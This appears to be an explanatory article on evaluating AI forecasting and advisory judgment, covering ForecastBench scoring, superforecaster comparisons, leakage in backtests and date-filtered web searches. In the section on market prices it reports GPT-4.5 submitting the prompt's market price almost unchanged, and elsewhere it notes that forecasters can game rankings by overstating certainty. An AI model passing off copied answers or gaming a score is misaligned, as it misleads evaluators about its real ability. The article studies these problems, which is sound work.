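# Testing AI judgment on events after the training cutoff and on constructed novel scenarios

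## What the tests try to measure and why they need new cases

Tests of AI judgment on new cases are a branch of AI evaluation, which measures what AI systems can do. They test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from enormous quantities of text, and people now consult them about investments, illnesses and public policy. Many tests of these models use questions with published answers, which a model that has read them can repeat without exercising any judgment. Researchers therefore build tests from events that happen after a model's training data ends, worlds whose rules, names or histories they have changed, and invented policy problems for which specialists grade the answers. They also build these tests because some of the advice people most want concerns situations that nobody has written about.

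Suppose a finance ministry asks a model for advice in a crisis. A third of the country's workers receive their wages in a digital token issued by a foreign company, and on a Friday evening the company stops exchanging tokens for ordinary money. The ministry has until Monday morning to decide what to do. It could guarantee the tokens at face value, limit sales, buy the tokens at a discount, or wait. Economists have written a lot about bank runs and currency collapses, and some of it applies, but no government has faced this combination.

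### The parts of good advice

Advisory quality here means how much better a person's decisions turn out, judged by that person's own aims, because of the advice. Nobody can observe it directly in the ministry's case, because nobody will see how the same weekend would have gone without the adviser. It is easier to study in parts.

One part is predicting what will happen: how many holders will try to sell on Monday, and whether shops will go on accepting the token. Another is predicting what each action would change. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, separate the two with a pair of toy examples. A person who sees clouds and wonders about taking an umbrella needs only a forecast of rain, since the umbrella has no effect on the weather. A policymaker who considers paying for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether rain dances cause rain. Write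 X for the choice, Y for the outcome and π for the payoff, which depends on both. The value of doing slightly more of X is then

dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X).

The first term is the direct effect of the choice on the payoff. Its size depends on Y, as an umbrella's usefulness depends on rain, so estimating it requires predicting Y. The second term includes ∂Y/∂X, the effect of the choice on the outcome, so estimating it requires knowledge of causes. The second term is zero for the umbrella, and the first term is zero for the rain dance.

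The cost of the ministry's guarantee depends on how many people claim it, and announcing the guarantee may stop the run. A model could be very good at forecasting the number of claims and useless at predicting the effect of the announcement. For example, it might have learned from the historical record that limits on withdrawals tend to come shortly before banks fail, and advise against limits for that reason, even though governments impose them because the banks are already failing. An intervention forecast predicts what would change if someone took a given action, and skill at ordinary forecasts does not ensure skill at these.

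A good decision requires more than predictions. *Decision Quality* (Spetzler, Winter and Meyer, 2016), a handbook for managers, lists six requirements: an appropriate frame, creative alternatives, reliable information, clear values and trade-offs, sound reasoning, and commitment to action. Commitment is up to the ministry, but finding alternatives and weighing aims are two more parts of the adviser's job. Finding alternatives matters because the best response may be a fifth option that the ministry has not considered, and accurate predictions about the other four will not reveal it. It also involves checking the frame, since the ministry may be asking how to rescue the token when it should be asking how to get wages paid next week. Weighing aims matters because protecting wage earners, sparing public money and discouraging the next reckless issuer conflict with one another. The adviser can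 explain what each option gives up, but the ministry must decide how much each aim matters.

The last part is recognizing when one doesn't know enough to judge. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) introduces the term "causal caution" for the tendency to withhold judgment when the evidence is insufficient, and treats it as separate from the ability to reason correctly about causes from given data. If an adviser admits that there is no good evidence on whether limits would calm people or frighten them, the ministry can see that it should prefer steps it can reverse. If the adviser offers a confident plan instead, the ministry has to judge for itself whether the causal claims are sound.

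### Why old cases cannot test it

Past crises are hard to use for testing a model as an adviser because the model may already know how they turned out. Suppose a researcher describes the state of the American banking system in early September 2008 and asks whether the government should let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail. The model has probably read the inquiries, the memoirs and much of the academic literature on what followed.

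*The Memorization Problem* (Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu, 2025) states the difficulty formally. Researchers want the answer of a hypothetical model trained in the same way but only on text from before the decision. They have only the answer of a model whose training data also includes the outcome. If that answer is correct, they cannot tell from it whether the model used analytical skill or recalled the outcome. A wrong answer is little more informative, because telling a model to ignore everything after 2008 does not remove what it has learned, and the model may just be imitating a worse forecaster. Checking for memorised facts and finding none does not help much either, because a differently worded question might bring them out.

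Hindsight also affects answers that contain no prediction. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about the housing market. A model trained only on text up to that date might well classify the article as optimistic, while a model also trained on later text about the crash may classify it as a warning. They suggest asking whether an analyst's answer would change if the analyst knew what happened next. The answer to almost any request for policy advice would change.

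Even if someone could erase the outcomes, a model could still repeat the conclusions that professionals have written down. Asked about an ordinary bank run, it can repeat central bankers' long-standing advice to lend freely to sound banks in a panic. That advice is useful in an ordinary bank run, even if the model got it from a book. But a right answer there doesn't show how well the model would judge the token crisis, which no professional has written about and where the standard advice may fail because the issuer is abroad and no central bank stands behind it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 tests of language models, makes the general point that memorising closely related material can undermine a test just as having seen the exact question can.

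### New dates, new surfaces and new structures

A case can be new in its date, its surface details or its structure, but surprisingly often it is new in only some of these ways.

A case has a new date if it happens after the model's training data ends. No model has been trained on next spring's inflation figure, for example, but the economy will be much like last year's, so a model that has learned how inflation usually behaves may predict the figure well.

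A case has a new surface if it presents familiar substance under unfamiliar names and details. A tester could take the Asian currency crisis of 1997, move it to an invented country, change the dates and rescale the figures. This works only if the model fails to recognise the original. Lopez-Lira and colleagues add that the model must also show some measurable skill on the disguised version. If it does badly, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the disguise removed information needed to answer.

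A case has a new structure, and counts here as an "unprecedented situation", if its causes or the way its parts fit together differ from those of any recorded case. The ministry's token crisis is meant to be an example. The boundary is not sharp, since nearly every crisis partly resembles an earlier one.

Tests on events after the training cutoff use new dates, but they have a new structure only when events happen to produce one, which testers can't control. Altered worlds have only new surface details when the tester changes just names and dates. When the tester changes a rule, as in altered-rule tasks, the structure is new too, though usually only slightly, and the tester can still work out the correct answer. Invented policy problems can have as much new structure as their writers can imagine, but they have no real outcome, so the grade depends on specialists, who may disagree. So the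 more closely a test case resembles the ministry's problem, the less there tends to be, apart from human opinion, to grade the answer against.

### Cutoffs, live tests, backtests and leakage

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date when its training data ends, according to its developer. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates its use with the question of whether anyone would detonate a nuclear weapon in 2023. A tester who already knows the answer can still put that question to a model whose cutoff falls before the end of 2023. The cutoff is less reliable than it looks. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers publish cutoffs to warn users about stale answers, not as a guarantee to researchers. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) avoids the term and uses the model's release date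 instead, since a model's training cannot include text written after that date.

A live test has models predict things that nobody knows yet and scores the predictions once the outcomes are known. The answers therefore can't be in the models' training data. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) presents LiveMacroEval, which has models predict headline American economic figures before their official release. ForecastBench does the same for a wide range of world events. The drawback is delay, because a question about next year takes a year to score.

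A backtest is a quicker alternative. The tester asks the model to answer questions as if it were some past date, about events whose outcomes are already known. In one of Eliseev and Seleznev's examples, the model receives the date 15 May 2005 and a few figures for American growth, inflation and interest rates at the time, and has to forecast the central bank's interest rate a year later. Economists have long tested statistical models in much the same way, re-estimating them on only the data available at each past date. Retraining a large language model for every date would cost far too much, so the tester has to ask the model to disregard what it learned about later events.

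A test suffers from leakage when information about the outcome reaches the model. Most obviously, the model may remember the outcome, but Paleka and colleagues describe a kind of leakage that needs no memory. Suppose that in 2025 a tester reuses a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that can tell it is taking the test in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, since a yes could not yet have been confirmed. Leakage is different from recency, the legitimate background knowledge that a model has more of for periods close to its cutoff. A model that has read last year's budget speeches may forecast this year's deficit better, as a human adviser would.

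### Scoring a probability

Forecasters give probabilities, and a single outcome cannot show a probability to be right or wrong. The usual remedy is the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the United States Weather Bureau. For an event that either happens or does not,

Brier score = (p − y)²,

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to an event that happens scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gives 0.8 to an event that does not happen scores 0.64. Always answering 0.5 earns 0.25 every time, which makes 0.25 a natural mark for knowing nothing. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his version runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double today's figures.

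The square is there for a reason. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She cannot change the second term on the right, which reflects how uncertain she is about the event. The first term is smallest, at zero, when she reports exactly what she believes. If q is 0.7, honesty gives an expected score of 0.21, retreating to 0.5 gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. If she were scored instead on the plain distance between p and y, honesty would have an expected penalty of 0.42 and claiming certainty only 0.30, so she would do better by exaggerating. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other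 report has a worse one. The Brier score is strictly proper. Simple accuracy, which counts a forecast as correct if it falls on the right side of 0.5, is not, because 0.51 and 0.99 get the same score. This matters for AI models because developers use such scores to choose between models and may also use them in training. Even under a strictly proper rule, honesty gives the best average score but not necessarily the best chance of ranking first. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who wants to top a table may do better to treat one result of a coming election as certain, and base many related forecasts on it, than to report honest odds.

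Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster is well calibrated at 70% if it rains on about seven in ten of the days to which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Calibration is the nearest thing forecasting has to a measure of knowing when one does not know, but on its own it can favour an uninformative forecaster. Paleka and colleagues imagine 100 cardinals in a conclave, one of whom will become pope. Giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish between them. A better-informed observer gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and about 0.5% to each of the rest. She is less well calibrated, since one in five of her 10% forecasts came true, but has a better Brier score, about 0.0085 against 0.0099, because that score also reflects how well the forecasts separate the winner from the others.

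Average Brier scores can undervalue skill at predicting rare events such as crises. Always giving 5% to events that happen 5% of the time already scores 0.0475, which leaves little room for improvement. Paleka and colleagues give the example of 100 questions, half about such rare events and half about events with even odds. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but can only give 50% on the other questions averages about 0.125. One who gives 5% to every rare event but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions averages about 0.10 and looks clearly better, even though a ministry worried about a collapse might well prefer the first forecaster.

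### Construct validity and criterion validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues illustrate it with GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school math word problems meant to test multi-step reasoning, where an answer must exactly match the correct number. A model might get the number right by reasoning or because it has seen the problem, and it might get it wrong by slipping in the arithmetic or misreading the text. To the extent that factors other than reasoning affect the score, the test is not measuring reasoning. Bean and colleagues advise testers to measure the components of a compound ability separately. This is a good argument for separate scores for each part of advisory quality, since a model that forecasts well may not be good at finding options.

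Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score predicts the real-world result one cares about. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) gives an example from psychology, in which a researcher might check whether scores on a new depression questionnaire correlate with negative affect, the tendency to feel distress. For AI systems, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes the predictive form of this check as testing whether a score predicts performance once the system is in use. For the ministry, the check would be whether officials who consult a higher-scoring model go on to make decisions that are better by their own standards. A test can pass the first standard and fail this one. Brier's 1950 paper opens with a complaint weather forecasters had made for decades, that the forecasts with the best scores may not be the most useful. A model could forecast the number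 of token sellers on Monday almost exactly, and the ministry could still choose badly because nobody had told it what a guarantee would do.

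## Live forecasts of events that have not yet happened

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a live test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people selected for unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments. In July 2026 the Institute reported that the best AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this, and a month later an outside analyst found that most of the AI systems had done worse than a publicly available market price. Assessing these claims requires some understanding of how ForecastBench calculates its scores.

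### How ForecastBench works

Every two weeks the organisers publish 500 yes-or-no questions, and forecasters submit a probability for each. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) describes two types of question. Half are dataset questions, which software writes by filling templates with published figures. One in September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a coming 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which the organisers take from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and from websites that pool their users' forecasts. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

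Karger and colleagues, who designed the benchmark, ask for up to eight forecasts on each dataset question, for dates from a week to ten years ahead. A ten-year forecast made in 2024 can't be scored until 2034, so the published results depend mostly on the shorter-term forecasts.

Each dataset question comes with the latest value of the figure concerned, and each market question comes with the market price from about ten days before the deadline. A contract that pays a dollar if an event happens and trades at 36 cents implies a forecast of roughly 36%, so the forecaster starts with a good answer. Entrants on the main "tournament" leaderboard get this price and may also use web searches, several models at once or any other tool. Models that get neither the price nor any tools are ranked on a separate "baseline" leaderboard.

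Raw Brier scores would be unfair when forecasters answer different questions, since someone who happened to get easy ones would look skilled. The organisers therefore adjust for difficulty. On a market question they subtract the market's own squared error:

adjusted score = (p − y)² − (m − y)²,

where p and y are the forecast and the outcome, as in the Brier score, and m is the market price on the day of the deadline. Suppose the market gives an event 0.7, a forecaster gives it 0.8, and it happens. The adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05, and the minus sign means that the forecaster beat the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so the organisers use a statistical model that treats each Brier score as the sum of the forecaster's general level, the question's difficulty and chance. If most of the people and systems that answered a question did worse on it than they usually do,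 the model counts it as hard. The two halves then get equal weight in the overall score, however many questions each contains.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown results as a "Brier Index", (1 − √B) × 100, where B is the adjusted score plus a constant for average difficulty. Always answering 50% scores about 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) first described the index as strictly proper and then withdrew the claim. On a single question, the square root of the Brier score is the distance between forecast and outcome, and scoring by that distance rewards exaggeration. But the organisers take the square root after averaging over many questions, so the ranking of forecasters doesn't change.

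A new entrant appears on ForecastBench's main leaderboard only after 50 days, because rankings based on fewer resolved questions are unstable. A preliminary leaderboard shows scores after about ten days, based only on dataset questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three of them had fallen below by mid-April.

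The human forecasts used for comparison come from a single exercise with a deadline of 21 July 2024. Karger and colleagues recruited 39 superforecasters and gave each of them 20 questions from a set of 200. About halfway through the nine-day exercise, they let the superforecasters see one another's forecasts, discuss them and take on more questions. Each question ended up with about eight forecasts, and the median counts as the superforecasters' answer. Another 500 people, recruited online, supplied a median for the general public.

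### From a clear human lead to probable parity

The superforecasters won that first comparison. Their average Brier score was 0.096, against 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Karger and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for the gap between superforecasters and model, meaning that if the two were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The best models had all received the market prices, and the best one without them scored 0.136. Giving the models recent news articles did not help. Many market questions were still open at the time, so the organisers scored forecasts on these against the latest crowd forecast, which favours anyone who stays close to the crowd.

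The models then improved fairly steadily. In October 2025 the best of them, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better), and Bastani and colleagues projected that the models would match the superforecasters in November 2026. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported that the gap had narrowed to 0.017 by January. Two outside entries shared second place. xAI let its Grok model search the web and run code, and averaged eight of its forecasts. Cassi, a forecasting company, built a longer pipeline that breaks a question into smaller ones, retrieves recent articles, and combines several models.

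Parity may have come slightly ahead of that schedule. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind entry. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the same direction would appear about 41% of the time. The data therefore give no reason to reject equality, but they don't establish it, because a comparison with few resolved questions can easily miss a real difference. The DeepMind entry's gap is also much harder to attribute to chance than Cassi's, although both count as "indistinguishable".

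On dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. This is unsurprising, since these questions reward looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. On market questions, Cassi's system became the first publicly named AI system to rank above the superforecasters. The Institute considers this result more significant because market questions often require judgment about one-off events.

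The Institute qualified its claim, noting that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, that the comparison since then relies on extrapolation that gets less reliable with time, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The extrapolation is necessary because the newest systems and the superforecasters have no questions in common. On dataset questions, they are compared through older models that share some questions with each group. On market questions, both are compared with the market price, which assumes that the market was as hard to beat in 2026 as in 2024. A change in the markets' accuracy would bias the comparison, against the newer systems if the markets have become more accurate and in their favor if the markets have become less accurate.

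A new round with superforecasters would settle much of this. The Institute announced one for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public as of early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, since its customers pay for superforecasts that an AI system might supply for a few dollars. Most of its objections can still be checked. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, which appeared about a week after the Institute's report, first objects to comparing systems that keep improving with a human baseline frozen in July 2024. The Institute lists the same point among its caveats. A fixed baseline can show whether AI systems have reached the level that a particular group of people showed in 2024, but not how they would do against the same people today, who would probably use AI systems in their research.

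Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked "largely alone, with minimal updating". This is too strong, since Karger and colleagues describe a group stage, but the exercise was less thorough than Good Judgment's paid work. The company normally puts at least 16 superforecasters on a question, has some of them challenge the group's reasoning, and revises the forecast as news arrives. In research from its founders' earlier project, teams forecast better than individuals. The 2024 baseline therefore probably understates what superforecasters can do at their best, though nobody has measured the difference on these questions.

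The most important objection for advice is that the questions may have new dates but a familiar structure. Two of the Institute's own examples of market questions are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Anyone can start on these from sports or climate records. Good Judgment's clients, by contrast, tend to ask about situations with little data, and they often need help deciding what to ask. In Good Judgment's trials, AI systems drafted questions that presupposed nonexistent data or left it unclear what would count as a yes. ForecastBench cannot detect this weakness because its organisers write or select every question.

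Good Judgment's remaining objection is that the best AI systems may be collecting market prices and passing them on. Bastani and colleagues at the Institute had reported a clear case of this in October 2025. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within half a percentage point of the price. Cassi's system instead makes its own forecast and compares it with the market price. If the two differ a lot, a model reviews the forecast and may change it. That step improved the system's score by nearly 0.01 when the top AI entries trailed the superforecasters by 0.017.

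### What a score means when the prompt contains a good answer

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) tried to measure how much forecasters add beyond the market price. The analysis covers 423,396 forecasts on resolved market questions from 33 rounds of ForecastBench and tests the 527 entries that had at least 50 such questions each. Because the adjusted score on a market question is the forecaster's squared error minus the market's, a forecaster who always submitted the deadline price would average exactly zero. Dominus estimated the uncertainty in each entry's average by recalculating the average on 2,000 random resamples of the entry's questions.

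With 527 tests, a few entries would look better than the market by luck. Dominus therefore applied a standard correction that holds the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were worse than the market and none was demonstrably better. Dominus describes the 442 as having done worse than the price they were shown, but the test uses the price on the day of the deadline, which is about ten days newer. The newer price is harder to beat because it is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843 for the older one on 3,175 questions for which both are known. Even against the older price, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better, though this comparison does not include a significance test.

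The superforecasters were one of the two entries that came closest to beating the market. On the 57 market questions from their 2024 round that have since resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003. The difference, 0.0173, is about a sixth of the market's error. It equals the gain from forecasting 71.2% instead of 68.3% on every question, if every event then happened. Summed over the 57 questions, the difference is just under 1, so a single question on which the market was almost certain and wrong, and the superforecasters almost certain and right, would be enough to produce the whole lead. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.0016 to 0.0354, so the lead is probably real but could be tiny.

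Cassi's system beat the market by 0.0220, with an interval from 0.0055 to 0.0403. Dominus argues that it is fair to read this result and the superforecasters' result without the correction for 527 tests, because other people had singled out these two forecasters before the analysis. The argument works for the superforecasters, whom the designers chose in advance, but it is weaker for Cassi's system, which the Institute singled out because it had already topped the leaderboard, partly on the same questions. Some of its lead over the market may therefore be the same luck that helped it top the leaderboard. Still, the result counts against the suspicion that Cassi's system only repeats market prices, since a system that just looked up the latest price would score zero.

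ForecastBench runs its own models, which have no search tools, twice on the same questions, once with the market price and once without it. On market questions, their typical index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.93. The price therefore accounted for nearly all of the models' apparent skill, and their adjustments to it made the forecasts slightly worse. This result is only weak evidence about systems that can search for information, but it shows how misleading the published index can be.

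Copying the forecast given in the prompt scores 70.93 on the index. A system with an index of 72 would therefore have added about 1.1 points to what was in the prompt, while the superforecasters, at 75.6 in August 2026, added 4.7. The two indexes look almost equal without the score for copying, which Dominus recommends printing on the leaderboard. The published index can also mislead over time. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August, although their forecasts hadn't changed, because harder questions had entered the pool and the constant in the formula had risen.

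Copying a prediction market can still be a sensible way to forecast, because the market combines the views of many people with money at stake. An adviser would be foolish to ignore it. About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves a forecaster little to add. But copying makes it hard to infer how good a system's own judgment is. Stewart points out in a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum that an AI forecaster is attractive because it could answer any question a person thinks up, and that this advantage largely disappears if it first needs a human crowd's forecast. The finance ministry with the failing token, for example, has a weekend to act, and even if somebody opened a market on Monday's sales, there would be none on what would happen under each of the ministry's four options.

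### Contests on the same questions

A fairer contest would have people and AI systems answer the same new questions at the same time, with the people's answers hidden. FutureEval, run by the forecasting website Metaculus, comes close. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the contest held between January and April 2026. Ten "Pros", forecasters whom Metaculus selects for their record on the site and for explaining their reasoning, answered 99 questions in private. They had three days for each question and could confer. The AI systems answered in the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' forecasts. The questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver in the quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March.

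Metaculus combined the ten Pros into one team and ten bots into another. It picked the bots by their results on questions the Pros had not answered, so a bot could not get into the team by being lucky on the questions that counted. On a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the bots' score against the Pros is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability).

Zero means a tie and a negative score means the Pros did better. The bot team averaged −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, roughly what it would get by forecasting 41% where the Pros forecast 50%. In spring 2026 its average was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. For the most recent season, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26, which corresponds to the Pros forecasting 50.13% where the bots forecast 50%. That is very close to a tie (p = 0.935). Individual Pros did better than this score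 suggests, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

Two of Good Judgment's objections do not apply to these results, because the human baseline is recent and the humans could confer. Its July remark that Metaculus's Pros were still winning by a large margin is also now out of date. Hiding the Pros' forecasts prevents bots from copying them directly, but a bot that searches the web may still find a market price for a similar question. Every question resolves within months, so the contest does not test forecasts over several years.

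Plain models are weaker than these bots, which combine several models with search and other tools. When Metaculus (2026) launched FutureEval in February, it projected that plain models would pass its community forecast, which pools its users' predictions, by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes plain models as approaching the community forecast in May but still far behind the Pros. A ministry official who opens an ordinary chatbot is therefore not using the system that tied with the Pros. The gap may be short-lived, since the same blog estimated in November that plain models were only about six months behind the specialised ones.

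AI systems have also beaten people in an open contest. On 5 September 2026 a bot won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal competition with hundreds of entrants, and other bots came second and fifth. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* notes that the entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters and that the contest lasts only four months. Jeffrey Liang spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on the winning bot, which beat four start-ups that had raised over $15 million between them. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who also works with one of the AI forecasting companies, says he now thinks the best language models are close to the best humans on social and political questions. A year earlier he had written that they could not compete.

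Betting is a check on copying, because a trader who agrees with the price has no reason to trade. The Hindustan Times article mentions FutureSearch, a company whose system bets when its forecast differs from the market price and had gained 6% on $100,000 since June. A developer at another company turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, the sixth-best return in that market's history, but people hear about such returns because they are extreme. A 6% gain over a few months could also be luck. Both results are hints that some systems can find mistakes in market prices, but a record covering every trader who uses AI would be much better evidence.

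Prophet Arena is another live test built on prediction markets. Its default measure is the Brier score, and it also offers measures drawn from statistical modelling, psychometrics and utility theory, according to *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*. The choice of measure matters because, as Dominus explains, a model can get a good Brier score on market questions by repeating the market price, but it would earn no betting profit that way.

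The Financial Times compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on forecasts of US Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment summarises the test in *Not So Fast*. It was a backtest starting in November 2024, so despite controls on what the model could know, it lacked a live test's protection against leakage. The AI system did about as well as the market and listed market trackers as a main source in its explanations. The newspaper concluded that the system did not yet have the judgment to see where the market was wrong. Good Judgment contrasts this with September 2025, when superforecasters stayed at 100% for a rate cut that did happen, while the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was better than the market's by 0.0064, but it would have been worse by 0.15 had there been no cut. A single success like this is weak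 evidence that superforecasters forecast better than the market.

### Choosing among new ventures

A live test can require comparing options, as advisers usually must. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) ran a tournament on 30 ventures that were raising money on Kickstarter, a website where the public funds new products, and whose outcomes were still unknown. Language models compared the ventures two at a time, making 870 comparisons, enough to cover every pair in both orders. These comparisons produced a ranking by expected success. The researchers also collected judgments from 346 managers and three investors, then checked every ranking against what happened.

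The study measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real one and about 0 if the two are unrelated. The best model reached 0.74, while the human results ranged from 0.04 to 0.45. The models had no market price to copy, at least not in the form that ForecastBench supplies, so the result is a useful complement to the forecasting contests. Its weakness is that there were only 30 outcomes, however many comparisons the models made. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.74 measured on 30 cases is compatible with a true value from about 0.5 to 0.87, and one of 0.45 with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.7. The 0.74 is also the top score among the models tested, so it may partly reflect luck. The models' advantage is large enough to take seriously, but another 30 ventures could shrink it considerably.

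Ranking ventures resembles advising an investor who cares about the same kind of success. If the investor is one small backer among many, their choice has little effect on the outcome, so they mostly need a good forecast, like someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Success here means raising money from the public, so a backer who cares about whether a venture delivers its product or earns a profit would need a different ranking.

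A founder who asks the same model whether to lower the price, delay the launch or drop the project needs intervention forecasts, which predict what would happen under each choice. Ranking ventures does not test these. The tournament also supplied the options, so it did not test whether forecasters could think of a venture beyond the thirty listed or recognize that the investor would be better off keeping the money.

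Conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens, come a step closer to answering the founder's question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026), which draws on conversations with Forecasting Research Institute staff, reports that the Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The staff expected the systems to have improved since, but thought they were still behind the top superforecasters.

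## Forecasts of past events and the problem of leaked answers

Backtests avoid the long wait for a live test's results, but the tester has to hide the outcomes from the model. The model may have learned them in training or may find them in a web search.

The obvious safeguard is to use only events that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff. Paleka and colleagues explain that this leaves few questions, because each must resolve between the cutoff and the day of the test. That window is shrinking, since developers now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster. Having fewer questions makes scores noisier, and a short window allows only short-term forecasts, which may be a poor guide to skill at longer ones. Comparing several models shortens the window further, because the questions must resolve after the latest cutoff. If developers began to update their models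 continuously, there would be no window at all. Testers therefore have a strong reason to use older events and look for other ways to hide the outcomes.

### Questions that give away their answers

The example of Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday showed that a model can sometimes work out an answer from the date of the test. The same flaw occurs in published datasets. Paleka and colleagues examined one made up of questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One question was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. By January 2024 it could only have resolved to yes, so a forecaster that knows how the researchers chose their questions can answer correctly without knowing anything about Sudan. At least 3.8% of the questions in this dataset resolved early in this way, and in another dataset at least 10% were trivial for the same reason. Researchers can avoid the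 problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the day of the test, but this removes many long-range questions.

Some researchers get more questions by having a language model write them from later news articles. News mostly covers things that happened, so the answer is yes too often, and many questions are too specific for anyone to have asked in advance. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on part of such a dataset and tested it on later questions without giving it any news. It picked the right answer out of four up to 80% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The model had no obvious source of information about events in 2024, so it was probably picking up patterns in the wording.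 When they rebuilt the dataset with a newer question-writing model and better instructions, accuracy was still 55%.

News-based questions also include too few of the failures that an adviser most needs to anticipate. Suppose a company shuts down early in 2025. In 2024, someone could reasonably have asked what its revenue would be in the third quarter of 2025, and the right answer would have been zero. But few journalists write about a company after it closes, so a question writer working from later news will probably never ask about that revenue.

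### Searches that return later knowledge

Most forecasting systems search the web, and in a backtest the tester usually limits the search to pages from before a given date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how well such limits work. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus, searched Google for pages dated before each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question. A language model graded every page for information from after the question opened, and found some in about a third of them. For 71% of the questions at least one page gave a strong hint, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. With DuckDuckGo the figures were higher, at 81% and 55%. The grader agreed with human labels on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most of its disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

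Later information leaked into the search results in several ways. For a question about whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024, the search returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but had updates through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article beside a list of related stories that included one about a launch in December 2023. A page about NATO had 2020 as its last update date but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023. A page can also leak an answer through what it omits. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the search returned a detailed timeline of their conflict up to 2025 that included no war.

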